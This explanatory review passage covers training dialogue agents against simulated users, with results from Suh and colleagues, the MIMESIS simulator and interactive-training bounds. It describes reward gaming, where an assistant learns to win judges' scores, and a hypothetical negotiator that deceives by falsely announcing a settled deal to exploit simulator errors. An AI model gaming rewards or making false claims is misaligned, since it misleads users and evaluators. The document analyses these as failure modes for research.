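Suh and colleagues next tried larger models as simulators. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7, 61.5 and 64.8 percent of the checklist items, respectively. Only the increase to 32 billion made a measurable difference. The larger fine-tuned simulators also predicted people's messages better.

When newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters role-played users, the assistants trained with them met 57.5 and 59.2 percent, compared with 57.7 percent for the original. Suh and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't help role-playing simulators. It may still have a small effect, because the assistant trained with the larger model won 53.3 percent of comparisons against the one trained with the smaller model, just outside the margin of error. A more capable model may write more fluently in the user's role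 without reacting more as a real user would.

They also tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. One was a second fine-tuned simulator, trained on conversations recorded with different ChatGPT models. The table gives the average reward on a scale of 0 to 100. The assistant in the last row learned from recorded conversations, without a simulator.

| Assistant trained with | Role-playing user | Fine-tuned user | Second fine-tuned user |
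|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Role-playing model | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-playing, real openings and varied users | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |
| Recorded conversations only | 87.8 | 80.9 | 80.9 |

The first two trained assistants score almost as well as the third when they talk to the role-playing user, but 6 to 10 points lower than the third when they talk to the second fine-tuned user. In longer conversations with the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained on that user had a larger lead over one trained on a role-playing user.

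Part of each drop occurs because the fine-tuned users are harder to please. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing model loses 15.6 points when tested with the fine-tuned user, but the untrained assistant also loses 7.6, so about half of the trained assistant's drop comes from the harder user rather than a failure to transfer.

With the fine-tuned simulated user, the same assistant still scores 12 points above the untrained one, although people saw no improvement. One likely reason is that this test used the reward from training, so an assistant that had learned to get high scores from the judges would do well whichever simulated user it was tested with. The human study also covered only writing, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

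Suh and colleagues trained the assistant in the last row on single replies, without a simulator. They gave it the first part of a recorded conversation, had it write the next message, and rewarded it with the judges' score for that message. On WildBench it met 61.0 percent of checklist items and was about even with the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3 percent of comparisons between the two. It beat the assistants trained on each of the three role-playing simulators. WildBench suits this training method because it also tests single replies to recorded histories. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. These results suggest that training with a poor simulator can be worse than training without one, though nobody tested the assistant trained without a simulator with people.

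### A fitted simulator for agents that use tools

*MIMESIS* (October 2026) extends the idea from chat assistants to agents. The researchers trained a simulator, also called MIMESIS, to predict people's messages in 62 collections of conversations. They then added 2,155 conversations in which people had explained why they wrote each message and how they took each reply. From these they identified 13 awkward habits, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned, or adding requirements late. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward the simulator for showing these habits at plausible moments.

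In a τ-bench test, a fixed agent's success rate was 63.6 percent with people and between 82 and 84 percent with leading prompted models simulating the users. With purpose-built simulators, including MIMESIS, the rate stayed within 10.3 points of the human figure. This comparison may be flawed, because the human figure is identical to the one in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, where the agent was GPT-5.2, while the MIMESIS researchers describe their agent as GPT-5.5. If they reused the earlier human result, the stronger agent could account for part of the prompted models' apparent leniency.

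A Qwen3-8B agent trained with MIMESIS as its simulated user outscored one trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine unfamiliar user models. It averaged 29.5 across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for the other agent. Its lead ranged from 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Turning the simulator's private thoughts into coaching notes during training raised the mean to 31.1.

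The advantage is less uniform in individual environments. Excluding one test in which Claude Opus 5 refused to play its part, the agent trained with MIMESIS did better in 52 combinations of environment and user, worse in 15 and equally well in 4. Its average success rate across users rose from 6 to 21 percent in the FunctionGym environment, but only from 14.1 to 15.6 percent on the τ-bench customer-service tasks, where it improved with five of the nine users.

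No people took part in these tests of the trained agents. Testing with nine unfamiliar simulators gives much better evidence than testing with one, but all nine are language models and may share faults. Their agreement shows that the agent had not merely adapted to MIMESIS, but not how much of the gain would remain with real customers.

### The case against training only on recordings

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* argues that a dialogue agent must train in conversations it helps to create. An agent that learns only to continue recorded conversations never encounters the results of its own mistakes. For example, if a tutoring program made an error in its first message, a real student would be confused or object, and the conversation would take a course that is rare in the recordings.

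The researchers support this with two bounds. Let $H$ be the number of turns and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward in any turn. The first bound compares the trained agent $\pi$ with the speakers in the data, $\pi_{\text{data}}$:

$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{data}})| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is how far the agent's choices at turn $i$ differ from those speakers'. An early difference counts for more because it affects every later turn. If the difference is the same at each turn, the sum is 15 times that amount over five turns and 55 times over ten, so it grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.

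The second bound covers practice with a simulator:

$$|J(\pi, P_{\text{dep}}) - J(\pi, P_{\text{sim}})| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

It has the same form, but $\delta_i$ is the difference between the simulator's replies and people's. This difference is averaged over conversations between people and the *trained* agent, so a simulator that is accurate on old recordings can still have a large $\delta_i$.

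Their remedy, *calibrated interactive training*, fine-tunes the simulator on recorded conversations, freezes it, and then trains the agent through conversations with it. They compared it with the alternatives on two tasks, using a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as the agent. In one task, the agent helps a user revise a document and is scored by the revised document's BLEU similarity to a target text. In the other, it helps a simulated student solve mathematics problems.

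| Training | Document editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Recorded histories | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

The mathematics result supports the argument, since training in live conversations beat training on recorded histories by 4.3 points with the prompted simulator and 6.5 with the fine-tuned one. In editing, training with the fine-tuned simulator beat training on recorded histories by less than the variation between runs. Training with the prompted simulator made the editing agent considerably worse than no training.

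An advocate of offline training would reply that the two bounds have the same form, so they don't establish which method is better. That depends on whether the agent's departures from the recordings are larger or smaller than the simulator's errors, and a conservative penalty can limit those departures. The first bound covers both improvements and failures, because an agent that performs much better than the recorded speakers has to differ from them. The quadratic growth also assumes a reward at every turn. When the only reward comes at the end, as in these experiments, the same reasoning gives a bound that grows in proportion to the conversation's length.

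The advocate of conservative offline training could also object to the comparison. The recorded-history agent learned single replies, and the researchers did not test conservative Q-learning, which estimates how a message affects later turns. The fine-tuned simulator learned from conversations in which Qwen3-235B, not a person, played the user, so it may only have become better at imitating that larger model. The experiment therefore lacked the real reactions that recordings of customers contain.

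The case against static data is then narrower but still serious. An agent can't learn from recordings how to recover from mistakes that nobody in them made, and a good Q-function doesn't supply the missing replies. The experiments favour a carefully fitted simulator where recovery matters. They give no reason to prefer a prompted simulator to recordings in general, since recorded histories did better on average across the two tasks, as they did for Suh and colleagues on WildBench.

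### Why a better frozen simulator can still be exploited

Fitting a simulator to human conversations corrects its errors in situations that the conversations contain. Training an agent against the simulator then rewards the agent for exploiting the errors that remain. Suppose the negotiator that can repeat its demand or compromise can also announce that the deal is already settled, a tactic that no recorded negotiator used and that earns 8 points when it works. The simulator goes along with this tactic 80 percent of the time, while people do so 30 percent of the time. Refitting the simulator makes its reactions exactly right only for the two familiar tactics.

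| Tactic | Return with the old simulator | Return with the refitted simulator | Return with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the demand | 7.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Compromise | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Announce a settled deal | 6.4 | 6.4 | 2.4 |

The refitted simulator is more accurate than the old one for two tactics and no less accurate for the third, but it produces a worse agent. The agent trained on the old simulator repeats its demand and earns 4.0 points from people, while the agent trained on the refitted simulator announces that the deal is settled and earns 2.4.

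Fitted simulators also have faults. Suh and colleagues found that their fine-tuned user sometimes repeated its previous message, so they had the program detect repeats and generate a new one. MIMESIS can exaggerate a trait. In one τ-bench task, the customer is a private person who wants a cheaper desk lamp. The human participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave both. The 9-billion-parameter MIMESIS kept refusing to give them and asked to be transferred. An agent that often dealt with such customers could learn to transfer people who only needed an explanation.

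Suh and colleagues suggest three protections. First, a developer can start simulated conversations partway through real ones and continue them for only a few turns, so that errors have less room to build up. However, this gives the agent less practice with moves that pay off later, such as asking a clarifying question. Second, the developer can use a simulator that reports its uncertainty. Third, people can talk to the newly trained agent, and the developer can add those conversations to the data and refit the simulator. Only this third option shows how people react to a tactic the agent has just learned, but it brings back some of the cost that simulation was meant to avoid.

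### What a sound test of transfer needs

The cheapest check is to test the agent with simulated users it did not train with. These should be built from different model families and data than the training simulators, and the judge that supplied the training reward should not score the results. Developers should also test the starting model with the same simulated users, because some are harder for every agent. To test the simulator itself, they should set aside human conversations that were not used to build it, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends. Otherwise, a simulator can look human because it has memorised the conversations it is compared with.

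Tests with people can be smaller than tests with simulators. The same researchers propose using simulators to compare many agents, then giving people a subset of the tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. Evaluators should report whether the agents rank in the same order in both tests. Each person should hold a whole conversation with one agent, and failed conversations should count, because the early negotiation agents lost most of their points in them.

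Small trials can reliably detect only large differences between agents. If two agents have success rates around 65 percent, a trial needs about 360 conversations with each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. For a 5-point difference it needs about 1,400. Most of the human trials of booking agents were smaller than this. Participants who play a role also have less at stake than customers who want their own money back, so a trial with volunteers may understate how quickly people lose patience.

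A test should record both what happened and what people thought of it. In the τ-bench study, people judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful, and 33 percent of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these disagreements probably come from errors in that version of the benchmark, and a customer can't see whether the agent changed the wrong record. But the check can't distinguish a partly finished task from a correct refusal, and it doesn't measure how tiresome the conversation was. Selecting agents only by the database check could therefore favor one that wears customers out, while using only ratings could favor one that promises a refund and never issues it.
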